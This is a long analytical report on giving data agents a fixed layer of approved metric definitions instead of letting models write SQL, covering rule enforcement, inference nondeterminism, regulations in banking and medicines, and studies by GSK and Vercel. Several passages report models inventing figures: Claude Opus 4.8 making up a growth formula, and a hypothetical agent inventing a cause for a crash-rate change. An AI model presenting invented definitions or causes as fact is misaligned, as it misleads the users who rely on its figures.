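Once the metric is identified, software can check the second rule by looking for the filter in the query. The last three rules require interpreting the question or the evidence, and GROUND left such decisions to the model. One difficult question asked for the year-over-year change in complaints, a metric with no approved definition. In all three runs, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a growth formula instead of declining to answer. The validator can compare a query with an approved formula, but none existed for this metric.

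The share of rules that software can enforce varies by organisation. Hong and colleagues classified 126 requirements from the policies for their airline, in-car and medical agents and judged that software could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. The share ranged from 94% for the in-car assistant to 60% for the medical records agent, whose policy a language model had written. The requirements that software couldn't enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation and common sense.

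Companies can sometimes rewrite a rule so that software can check it. The airline's policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and software can't reliably recognise such a request. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get no compensation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a less restrictive way to handle customer permission, in which the agent requests it through a tool that records the answer as structured data, so software doesn't have to interpret a sentence.

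Enforcing a judgement in software can be worse than leaving it to the model. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due. A separate call to the same model interpreted the text, and software enforced that interpretation. With a small model, the software blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. The agent scored 55%, compared with 63% when it worked from the conversation alone. In the project test, rewording the users' requests made the software misread only about 2% of them. But faultless projects under enforcement fell from 100% to 78%, because the misread requests led to wrong instructions, which the model followed.

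The formal rule can also be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues let a language model translate a written policy into formal rules, but they warn that the model may omit a condition or add one that the policy doesn't contain. They recommend checking that every written requirement has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats reliable translation as an unsolved problem. The West manager's rule is one line that an administrator can read and test. A policy with hundreds of lines of exceptions leaves much more room for mistakes, which the software will apply every time.

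## What does the fixed layer guarantee, and what is left to the model?

Software applies a metric definition the way it applies an access rule, at every call and whether or not the definition is right. A fixed computation layer can therefore calculate perfectly and still give a user the wrong answer. For the answer to be right, four premises have to hold:

1. The same inputs give the same figure.
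2. The figure follows the approved definition.
3. The definition fits the user's question.
4. The model reports the figure faithfully.

The architecture guarantees that figures are repeatable and follow the definition. It can't guarantee that the definition fits the question, because users ask in ordinary language and the model has to interpret them. It also can't control what the model writes after the figure comes back. Zhang divides the problem in nearly the same way. Software can guarantee that an operation ran correctly on a stated version of the data, and it can check some of the model's claims about the result, but it can't establish that the user needed that operation.

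### What the architecture secures

A repeated request gives the same figure only if the data and the definition haven't changed. On Wednesday, the iOS crash rate for Tuesday 10 March was 3.0 per 1,000 sessions. Suppose some phones were offline on Tuesday and send another 40 crash reports on Thursday. An engineer who repeats Wednesday's request on Friday then gets 3.1, although nothing has gone wrong. To get 3.0 again, the company has to know which reports had arrived by Wednesday morning. Zhang recommends storing both when each fact was true and when the system recorded it. Software can then work out both the updated rate for Tuesday and the rate the company had on Wednesday.

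The figure also follows the approved definition, because the model can request a calculation but not change it. The remaining risks are ordinary software faults, such as a bug in the engine, and engineers can test for those.

But the approved definition can be wrong. Suppose a company that sells software subscriptions to other businesses counts every business with a subscription in use as an active customer, forgetting that its sales team set up 40 imaginary businesses for demonstrations. It has 1,300 real customers, but every dashboard, alert and agent reports 1,340. If analysts wrote their own queries, one might get 1,340 and another 1,300, and somebody would ask why. With a single definition, all the reports agree, so nobody gets that warning. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) makes the general point that answers agree perfectly when a system gives the same wrong answer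 every time.

The company can find such an error only by comparing the figure with an independent record, such as the list of businesses it invoices. Once it finds the error, one correction fixes every future report, and software can recompute the old figures from the raw data.

### A wrong answer from a perfect calculation

Some invented probabilities illustrate how much the open premises can matter for a covered question, meaning one that the defined metrics can answer.

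| What has to go right | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model chooses the right metric | 0.97 |
| The metric's definition fits what the user means | 0.98 |
| The source data is sound | 0.99 |
| The model reports the result faithfully | 0.98 |

The chance that all four go right is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 92%. About eight answers in a hundred are therefore wrong, even though the computation is always correct. Sound data is on the list because a repeatable calculation on bad data gives the same wrong figure every time.

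Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, so a question that leads the model to the wrong metric is no more likely than any other to end in a misleading report. This is doubtful, since a vague question could easily cause both. If the failures often occur on the same questions, fewer answers are wrong. In the extreme case, they all occur within the 3% of questions where the model chooses the wrong metric, and 97% of answers are right. If they never occur on the same question, the error rates add up to 8%, and 92% of answers are right. Zhang uses the same sum as an upper limit on an agent's errors, because it holds however the failures are related.

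If a model writes its own SQL, the calculation needs a fifth factor, the chance that the query is sound. If that chance were 0.90, the result would fall from 92% to 83%. A fixed layer raises this factor to 1, and a better engine can't improve the result beyond that. Halving the number of wrong metric choices would raise the result from 92% to almost 94%.

The invented probabilities may be too optimistic. At Dialpad, roughly one in five requests that ran through the approved interface gave a wrong answer, though those requests used older models.

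### Customers or accounts?

After the subscription company corrects its definition, a manager asks, "How many customers do we have?" The registry offers `active_customers`, which returns 1,300, and `active_accounts`, which counts the separate workspaces those customers have opened and returns 5,200. Salespeople often call a customer an "account", and the agent picks `active_accounts`. The request passes the permission check and returns 5,200 every time, and the manager tells the board that the company has 5,200 customers, four times the actual number.

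This mistake is easier to trace than one in generated SQL. The log contains the name of the metric, and a reply of "5,200 active accounts" would show the manager what the agent counted. With a generated query, somebody would have to know whether `COUNT(DISTINCT account_id)` counts businesses or workspaces.

Zhang proposes attaching an interpretation record to each result, listing what the agent assumed about the metric, the population, the period, duplicates and so on. Users can then confirm or correct these assumptions, but only if they read the record. Zhang also suggests running each plausible interpretation and asking the user only when the results differ materially. Here the agent would get 1,300 and 5,200, so it should ask. If every customer had exactly one workspace, both metrics would return 1,300 and the agent would not need to ask. Zhang presents this as a direction for research,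 and the model would still have to decide which interpretations are plausible.

### How agents turn vague words into calculations

Users also ask for things that don't resemble any metric name. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) studied what an agent does with words such as "unusual" and "high-risk". They wrote 250 requests about finance, human resources and public safety, and kept the 236 that were feasible. An agent based on GPT-4o received the schema, column descriptions, summary statistics and sample values, and wrote a query for each request. Mahmud and Kandogan inspected the queries and results by hand and found that 153 of the queries (65%) ran without errors but calculated something other than what the request meant.

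They put each failure into one of five groups. The table gives an example from each.

| Request | What the agent calculated | What was wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collisions | Collisions with at least ten people injured | The threshold was arbitrary | 28% |
| Sustained negative balance | Any balance below zero | One moment doesn't show a lasting state | 26% |
| Reportable incident | Incidents above a severity level inferred from the data | A policy defines the term | 19% |
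| Most demanding job titles | The most frequent job titles | Common jobs aren't necessarily demanding | 14% |
| Highest fatality rate | The highest number of deaths | A total isn't a rate | About 13% |

The agent did no better on the BIRD benchmark, where it failed in the same ways on 19 of 31 finance questions and 88 of 130 questions labeled challenging.

The 65% is a poor guide to how often a current data agent would fail. GPT-4o is an old model, the agent had no metric definitions, and Mahmud and Kandogan decided for themselves what each request meant. Some of their preferred calculations are also debatable. For "unusually large withdrawals", they suggest amounts more than two standard deviations above the average, but a $9,000 withdrawal may be routine for one customer and unusual for another. Their fatality rate divides deaths by collisions, whereas a city planner might want deaths per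 vehicle passing through the intersection. These disagreements support their broader argument, because the data alone can't settle what such words mean.

A fixed layer lets people define terms in advance. If a bank's risk team defines a metric called `high_risk_loans`, the agent only has to select it, and every answer uses the same threshold. If nobody has defined that metric, the agent may decline to answer, or it may pick a similar metric, such as `overdue_loans`, and present the result as the number of high-risk loans.

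A model can also reintroduce an invented threshold through a tool's inputs. The GPT-4o agent treated any withdrawal above 10,000 as unusually large. If a metric tool for withdrawals accepted a minimum amount, the model could enter the same 10,000. The software would apply the threshold correctly, but the model would still have made it up.

### A correct figure with an invented cause

Agrawal expects a limited set of tools to reduce the "hallucination surface", meaning the opportunities for the model to make things up. That is reasonable for queries, but the tools don't limit what the model writes in its reply. Suppose the tools return crash rates of 1.5 and 3.0 and a list of recent releases, and the model replies, "The crash rate doubled because version 8.2 uses too much memory." None of the tools returned anything about memory, so the model invented the cause, and the correct figures next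 to it make it more believable.

Software can check some kinds of claims. In Zhang's design, the agent links each claim to the result that supports it. Software then checks the claim, fills in the numbers from the checked version and marks any other text as uncertified. The check can also account for incomplete results. Zhang's search finds 343 accounts but returns only 100. If 12 of those are in Ohio, the true number is between 12 and 255, because any of the other 243 could be there too. The check would therefore accept "at least 12 accounts are in Ohio" but reject "12 accounts are in Ohio".

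A check that only looks for matching numbers is too weak. It would accept "The crash rate fell from 3.0 to 1.5" even if the rate had risen from 1.5 to 3.0. Khatchadourian gives a similar warning about claims that an account has exceeded a limit, since matching the numbers doesn't show which one is larger.

Zhang counts causal wording among the difficult cases. A table of crash rates doesn't contain the reason for a change, so software can't check the model's explanation against it. Zhang's method can certify only claims about what the database contains, not claims about the world. A company could still have software print the figures separately and label the model's explanation as a hypothesis.

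### What can be replayed exactly

Someone who doubts an answer can replay the calculation exactly if the company has kept the request, the versions of the definition and engine, and the data as it stood at the time. But a database that adds floating-point numbers in parallel may give totals that differ in the last digits. Storing money as exact decimals avoids this.

The model's output is harder to reproduce. A language model scores every possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

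In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes this mainly to changes in server load. Load can affect the text because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

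A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and it adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The token scores for one user's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are almost tied, the choice can flip, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. The number and version of the chips can also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and models that reason at length are especially sensitive to small early differences.

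Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab made the server add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

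Both birthplaces are correct, so the wording can change without changing the facts. But sometimes the answer changes too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems (2.5%) changed.

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks at temperature zero, repeating each task 16 times. Two small models gave identical output every time, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was only 12.5% consistent. SQL stayed stable even at a slightly higher temperature, while answers based on company filings drifted. Khatchadourian and Franco recommend small models for regulated work. But size alone doesn't explain the drift, because the even larger Qwen3-235B gave identical output every time once the server was fixed.

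In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian gave agents 50 invented compliance alerts, which they had to dismiss, investigate or escalate. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.0 Flash's recorded decision was the same in all three attempts for only 68% of the alerts. The true rate may differ, because the test software recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't read the model's answer.

When newer models run the same case again, they repeat their decisions more often than the steps that led to them. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases in compliance and data quality. It left temperature at the provider's default, so some variation was expected.

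| Average share of runs matching the most common result for the case | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools called, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Claude called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. In the first run it worded a search differently and found no earlier cases, while in the other two it found a record of 50. It made the same decision each time. With a metric tool, the equivalent of the reworded search would be a different filter or date range, which could easily change the figure.

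Two small models in the same study had to follow a fixed workflow of four tools, and every usable case repeated exactly over eight runs. The task and the models were also different, so this doesn't prove that the fixed workflow caused the consistency, but it is consistent with the idea that an agent with fewer choices has fewer ways to vary.

A company that runs its own model can now make the output repeatable with little slowdown. Xin and colleagues achieved exact repetition with only 4% to 17% more time per token than standard settings, although O'Neill (2026), in *Grounded Inference*, calls it "practically infeasible" at scale without giving up the parallel processing that makes models fast.

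However, not every "deterministic" setting works. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested such settings in two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Three of the four configurations passed every test with one Llama model, but all four produced mismatched scores with a Gemma model. Mismatched scores don't necessarily change the text, but they mean identical text isn't guaranteed. Qin and colleagues also note that a deterministic system can still give the wrong output.

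Companies that use a hosted model have less control. O'Neill warns that the provider can change the model without notice, so saving the temperature setting doesn't ensure that a run can be reproduced faithfully. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark.

Zhang proposes logging the model's output and replaying only the data system. For the crash question, the log would hold the engineer's question, the tool calls, their results and the reply. A reviewer can rerun the calls to confirm the 3.0 and read the reply to see what the model told the engineer. The software that executes the calls should write the log, because an omission is hard to notice when every record shares it. When Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record of 48 runs, the records still agreed perfectly.

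### What it means to shift correctness

Agrawal's claim that correctness shifts to system design is accurate for the calculation, but only partly for the answer. With the fixed layer, the model can no longer introduce faulty joins, wrong sums or forgotten filters. Someone investigating a wrong answer has to check the metric in the log, its definition, the source data and the wording of the reply. If the model had generated the query, they would also have to check the SQL, and Shen and colleagues found 27 types of error in generated SQL.

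An error that is easy to locate may still go unnoticed. The manager's figure of 5,200 customers is still a silent error, and the log helps only after somebody suspects a problem. Zhang describes such safeguards as containment because they limit the damage from a wrong choice but don't make the model less likely to choose wrongly.

Some of the remaining fixes are prompt design. The simplest way to prevent the manager's error may be to add "workspaces, not customers" to the description of `active_accounts`, though the model could still misread the description.

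## What do regulators require of a computed figure?

Agrawal claims that restricting the agent "simplifies compliance" and may be preferred in regulated settings. However, none of the 17 works Agrawal cites is a law, standard or regulator's guidance, so the claim has to be tested against the rules.

Suppose a bank tells its supervisor that it has lent £2.4 billion to property developers. The supervisor may ask which loans make up the total (traceability) and whether the bank can get the same total again from the same data (reproducibility). It is also likely to ask how the bank knows the calculation is right (validation), who approved the latest change to the definition of "property developer" (change control), who could see or alter the loan records (access control), and who is responsible for the figure.

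A bank could face all of these questions without using a language model. Most of the rules apply regardless of how a figure is computed, and only one restricts generative models.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Treatment of generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Basel principles on bank risk data | Published 2013 | Neutral |
| US guidance on model risk in banks | Issued April 2026, not enforceable | Outside its scope |
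| UK principles on model risk in banks | In effect since May 2024 | Neutral |
| Singapore's AI guidelines for finance | Issued October 2026, apply from October 2027 | Covered, not restricted |
| EU annex on AI in medicines manufacturing | Draft, under revision | Barred from critical uses in the 2025 draft |
| US and EU rules on electronic records | Older rules, with an EU revision proposed in 2025 | Neutral |
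| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with these duties delayed to December 2027 or later | Neutral |

### Adding up a bank's risks

During the 2008 financial crisis, many banks couldn't quickly work out how much they would lose if a particular borrower failed, because their loans, bonds and derivatives were in separate systems. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, responded in 2013 with principles on risk data aggregation, usually cited as BCBS 239. The principles apply mainly to the largest international banks.

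These principles are similar to the three tasks that Agrawal wants to take away from the model. Banks should aggregate risk data largely automatically, reconcile it with their accounts and work towards a single authoritative source for each type of risk. They should also keep a dictionary of terms, so that "exposure" means the same thing in every department. A registry of metric definitions is a dictionary of this kind that also includes how each metric is calculated.

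But the principles also require adaptability, the ability to answer unexpected requests, especially in a crisis. Suppose a supervisor asks for the bank's total lending to customers of one failing supplier. Nobody has defined that metric, so a fixed set of tools can't compute it, but a model that writes SQL might produce a first figure in minutes. The principles allow some manual work and expert judgement if the bank documents and controls it, so an analyst could check the generated query, record the check and send the figure. BCBS 239 is therefore a reason to use a fixed layer for routine reports, but not to forbid generated queries altogether.

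Many banks also lack a well-kept registry to compare generated queries against. Ten years after publishing the principles, the Basel Committee reported that only two of the 31 large banks it assessed complied with all of them.

### Guidance that covers neither the sum nor the agent

In April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines "model" more narrowly than is usual in this subject, as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't use such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

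The guidance therefore covers neither prompts nor system design. The £2.4 billion total is simple arithmetic, and an agent that writes the query for it falls under the footnote, so a bank can't cite the guidance as a reason to prefer a fixed layer.

The agent is still subject to supervision. The same footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this as granting no exemption from the usual expectations. The guidance isn't enforceable, but regulators can act against a bank whose poor control of model risk leads to unsafe practices.

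Some metrics do count as models. If the registry contains `expected_loan_losses`, which estimates how many borrowers will fail to repay, the guidance applies to it even though software calculates it the same way every time. Good practice includes testing its assumptions, comparing its forecasts with actual losses, and having independent experts challenge it.

Two warnings in the guidance apply especially well to a fixed layer. The first is that a sound model with accurate output can still be risky if someone misuses it. An agent would do this if it used a loss estimate designed for home loans to answer a question about credit cards. The second is that several models can go wrong together if they rely on the same data or assumptions. A single registry creates this dependence by design.

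More specific US rules may follow. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, still described the request as planned. In June, The Financial Express, citing unnamed sources, reported that regulators were questioning banks about their AI but not yet prescribing how banks should use it.

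### Britain's wider definition

British guidance covers more. *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, sets out five principles for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles apply "regardless of technology" and to models bought from vendors. In April 2026 the PRA amended the statement, but only to give newly approved firms 12 months to comply.

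The PRA's definition of a model allows qualitative inputs and outputs, so a language model that turns a question into SQL could fit it. The PRA expects risk to be higher when a model's output is hard to predict from its input or its results are hard to reproduce. A model that writes its own queries does worse than a fixed layer on both counts, because the same question can produce different outputs. It would therefore face stricter controls, but it wouldn't be banned.

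Regulators' expectations can also extend to a fixed layer. The PRA warns that rules and algorithms with fixed outcomes can become "vastly more complex", and it treats testing them for correct implementation as good practice. According to Better Regulation's copy of the first principle, if such a method is complex and matters to business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant parts of its model-risk framework, even if the method isn't a model. A plain total of loans probably wouldn't qualify, but a registry with hundreds of metrics that feed into one another might. The accounting firm KPMG (2025) reports that firms have made significant progress in identifying and validating these methods.

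Under the British text, each model also has an individual owner who is accountable for its development and use, and the people who validate the model should have had no part in building it.

British authorities show little sign of writing separate rules for AI agents. In a letter to the Chancellor, Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England reported that most firms at the Bank's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also supports technology-neutral rules. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, published a review of AI in retail finance in 2026. In its summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects regulators to keep the existing regime for holding senior managers responsible and clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

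### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has gone further than Britain or the United States. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines for all financial institutions. According to Digital Policy Alert, they cover all forms of AI, including generative models and agents, and firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from October 2027 and those on controls over a system's life cycle by October 2028.

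The guidelines leave the design to each firm. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that each firm should decide how to meet the expectations according to the nature and scale of its AI use. The authority plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance. A firm also remains accountable for AI that it buys from others (*Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, CNA, 2026). For a data agent, this would include a hosted language model and a vendor's semantic layer with AI features.

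A separate paper that the authority published with banks and technology companies in July 2026 does describe a design. MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026) summarises it as a set of checkpoints that validate an agent's actions before they take effect. When the agent proposes an action, such as a payment, a checkpoint tests it against the firm's limits. This is more like validating a generated query than giving the agent a fixed set of tools. The paper is an industry proposal, with pilots still to come, and it deals with payments, treasury and wealth management more than with reports. Still, it is evidence that a financial regulator can support giving an agent some freedom if software checks its actions.

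### The draft that names language models

Agrawal's strongest support comes from medicines regulation. The EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) set out how companies should make medicines safely and keep records of it. In July 2025, regulators consulted on Annex 22, a new part of these rules about AI. According to PharmTech (2026), it covers machine-learning models that are deterministic and static, meaning that their parameters don't change during use. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. According to Digital Journal, they may help with less critical tasks if a qualified person checks the output.

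This draft draws nearly the same line between deterministic and generative systems as the REGAL paper, but it wouldn't necessarily permit REGAL. Suppose a vaccine has to stay below 8°C, and a worker asks an agent for the highest temperature that batch 4471 reached. The model calls the right tool but enters 4417. The tool returns 7.6°C, the highest temperature for batch 4417, but batch 4471 had reached 9.1°C. If the worker relies on this answer to release batch 4471, the language model has affected a critical decision even though the tool worked correctly.

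A cautious company would therefore keep the language model out of this decision. The worker could pick the batch from a screen and get the temperature from ordinary software. The draft covers only systems that learned from data, so explicitly programmed software falls under the older rules on computerised systems.

A temperature query written by a language model could also fit, if specialists reviewed and tested it in advance and the company then installed it as ordinary software. No language model would run when the worker asked about the batch. The query's correctness would come from the review, regardless of who or what wrote the first version.

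The draft excludes language models by name, and a lack of repeatability can't be the only reason. A language model with fixed parameters can give identical output every time on a suitably configured server, which would make it both static and deterministic.

The final annex may not include the exclusion. The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments on the draft and expects the final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). According to GMP-Publishing's *Annex 22*, many respondents wanted a risk-based approach instead of a ban on particular technologies, and the agency held a workshop in the summer of 2026 after it began to reconsider the ban. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still treats the annex as a draft. A company that wants to justify a fixed layer can cite the annex as a sign of regulators' caution, but not yet as a legal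 requirement.

### Electronic records in medicines

The rules already in use for pharmaceutical records are older and do not favour a particular method. Part 11 of Title 21 of the US federal regulations covers electronic records that drug companies keep under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. It requires companies to validate their systems for accuracy and consistent performance, limit access to authorised people and control changes to system documentation. The system must also keep a time-stamped audit trail of actions that create, alter or delete a record, and changes must not hide earlier entries.

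The EU's counterpart, Annex 11, has similar requirements for validation, access and change control. It also calls for someone to be responsible for the business process and someone for the system. GMP-Publishing's notice shows that regulators proposed revising Annex 11 in the same consultation as Annex 22.

Many casual questions wouldn't add anything to the audit trail that Part 11 requires, because an agent that only reads data doesn't create, alter or delete a record. But if someone copies the agent's figure into a required record, such as the file for a batch of vaccine, the company needs to show that the system that produced the figure works as intended.

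Validating a fixed layer is a familiar software task, because engineers can test each version of a definition against known data. A system that writes a new query for every question is harder to validate. The company could review and approve each query before using its result in a record, or try to show that the whole system is reliable enough. The second option would be difficult given the error rates that most studies of generated queries report.

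### Why the AI Act leaves out most reports

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by how it is used. Apart from prohibitions, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems in listed fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples, and Euronews (2025) mentions software that analyses CVs or assesses loan applications. Most internal reporting is outside the high-risk rules because it doesn't fall into any of these fields. An agent that reports last month's revenue to a manager is one example.

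Whether a system is high-risk can depend on how a metric is used. Suppose a call centre has a metric called `calls_per_hour`. Using the total to decide how many desks to rent is ordinary planning. If the agent ranks individual employees by the metric to help decide whom to promote or dismiss, the system would probably be high-risk, whether the figure came from a fixed tool or from generated SQL.

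An amending regulation delayed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for systems in the listed fields, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Three of the duties matter most for a computed figure:

- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked. Either a log of metric requests or a log of SQL could do this.
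- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to interpret the output, override it and stay alert to the danger of trusting it too readily. A reply labelled "calls per hour, all teams, June" is easier for a manager to question than thirty lines of SQL.
- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The system must be suitably accurate and perform consistently, and its instructions must state its accuracy. A fixed layer helps, but the stated accuracy should cover the whole system, including how often the model picks the wrong metric.

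The Act doesn't require identical output every time. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a metric engine on its own isn't an AI system, but the agent that calls it is. The draft Annex 22 makes a similar distinction. A fixed layer can therefore put the calculation under ordinary software rules instead of rules written for AI, but the AI rules still apply to the agent that calls the layer.

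### Which design meets the requirements?

Outside the draft Annex 22, a fixed layer and a generated query that someone logs and reviews could both meet the six requirements, but they take different amounts of work.

| Requirement | Fixed layer | Generated query, logged and reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The log names the metric, inputs and version | The log holds the SQL, which a specialist has to read |
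| Reproducibility | Run the same metric version on saved data | Run the saved SQL on saved data |
| Validation | Test each definition when it changes | Review each new query |
| Change control | Approve changes to definitions | Also track changes to the model, prompt and context documents |
| Access control | Permissions on tools or on the database | Permissions on the database |
| Responsible person | The metric's owner | The person who approves the query |

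An auditor can check a published figure by rerunning the saved SQL on the saved data, without having the model write the query again, so reproducibility is less of an obstacle for generated queries.

Validation takes far more work when queries are generated for each question. Suppose a bank has 200 metrics and its staff ask 50,000 questions a month. With a fixed layer, the bank has to validate 200 definitions and retest them when they change. Manually reviewing 50,000 generated queries at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours a month, the work of roughly 26 full-time employees. But if only 500 of the answers went into regulated reports, reviewing those would take about 42 hours.

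A bank could therefore use a fixed layer for the figures it reports every month and have specialists review occasional queries for anything else. The banking rules don't require it to treat a casual question about branch opening hours like a report to its supervisor.

Change control for a fixed layer is also harder than the table suggests. If a provider replaces its hosted model, the formulas stay the same, but the agent may start to choose different metrics. The company should then retest those choices, even though nobody has edited the registry.

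### A test on drug-safety records

A study from the drug company GSK gives some idea of how much a reviewer would have to catch. *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation* (Painter, Chalamalasetti et al., 2025) tested generated queries on the company's database of suspected side effects, which has more than 500 tables, the largest with nearly 1.3 billion rows. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for such effects, is heavily regulated because an incomplete count of cases could hide a danger to patients.

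The team took 60 questions from the logs of real users and gave them to GPT-4 under three conditions. In the first, GPT-4 could use a 290-page description of the whole schema. In the second, it also had a document in which safety experts explained the important tables, terms and rules in plain language. In the third, it had only the schema of 33 essential tables. An expert compared each of GPT-4's queries with a correct one written by hand.

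| Information supplied | Correct | Needed one or two small edits | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 5 (8.3%) | 8 | 47 |
| Full schema and experts' document | 47 (78.3%) | 8 | 5 |
| Schema of 33 tables | 6 (10.0%) | 24 | 30 |

One question was how many follow-up letters the company had sent to patients. The database has no table of letters. Staff store them as attachments with "FU Attempt" in the classification, a convention that appears in the experts' document but not in the schema.

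Two features of the study may exaggerate the gain. First, the software cut the documents into pieces of 1,000 characters and gave GPT-4 only the seven most relevant to each question, so it could easily miss a table that the query needed in the 290 pages of schema. Second, the 33 essential tables came from the correct answers to the 60 questions. The experts' document also described 33 essential tables, so it may have suited these questions unusually well. But finding the right tables wasn't enough, since the third condition produced only one more correct query than the full schema did.

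Painter and colleagues cite a fall in p-value from 0.1655 to 0.0006 as statistical support for the improvement. But these p-values appear to come from tests of whether success depended on question difficulty within each condition, not whether the document helped. Even without a test, the rise from 5 correct queries to 47 is far too large to be luck.

Even with the document, 13 of the 60 queries were wrong or needed edits, and only six of the 12 hardest were correct. Painter and colleagues see promise for routine use once the hardest questions are excluded, because 41 of the other 48 queries were correct. If the queries were used to produce figures for a safety report, someone would still have to find the seven that were wrong or needed edits. The expert in the study had a correct query for comparison, but a reviewer at work would usually have only the generated SQL.

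GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer evidence from drug safety is scarce. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from August 2026, found only four main experiments on searching literature, documents or data in this field, including the GSK study. The European Medicines Agency plans guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance, according to its note that discusses Annex 22.

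In the more recent test by Liao and colleagues, AI systems answered almost none of the finance questions correctly, even with extracts of the relevant rules. Those extracts may have been incomplete, but a bank still can't assume that a good context document will bring its accuracy close to GSK's 78.3%. It would have to measure accuracy on its own questions.

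## Do stronger models make the restrictions unnecessary?

Many of the failures described so far come from models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4 in the drug-safety study. Opponents of fixed metrics argue that engineers add a restriction to prevent a mistake, such as a bad join or an invented table name, and the restriction stays in place after a later model stops making that mistake. It still needs maintenance, and it may block questions that the new model could answer. On this view, a company that builds an elaborate fixed layer today is spending money to prevent mistakes that newer models no longer make.

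Vercel, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of a data agent that their own staff use. All three give the model a good deal of freedom.

### Vercel removes most of its tools

Vercel, a web-hosting company, has an agent called d0 that turns employees' questions in Slack into SQL. According to Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, the first version had 17 tools, including ones for searching the schema, finding join paths, planning the query and checking its syntax. The engineers had to readjust these constraints for every new model and spent more time maintaining them than improving the agent.

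The second version has two tools. One runs shell commands, so the model can list, search and read files, and the other executes SQL. The engineers tried both versions on five typical queries, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the second.

| Five test queries | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 4 | 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
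| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The success rates differ by a single query, which could easily be luck. The gain in speed is more convincing. The old agent spent 724 seconds and 100 steps on its worst query before failing, while the new one solved the same query in 141 seconds. If the time averages include that query, the new agent was still about 2.6 times as fast on the other four. (The averages can't all be right, because if one query in five took 100 steps, the average number of steps must be at least 20.)

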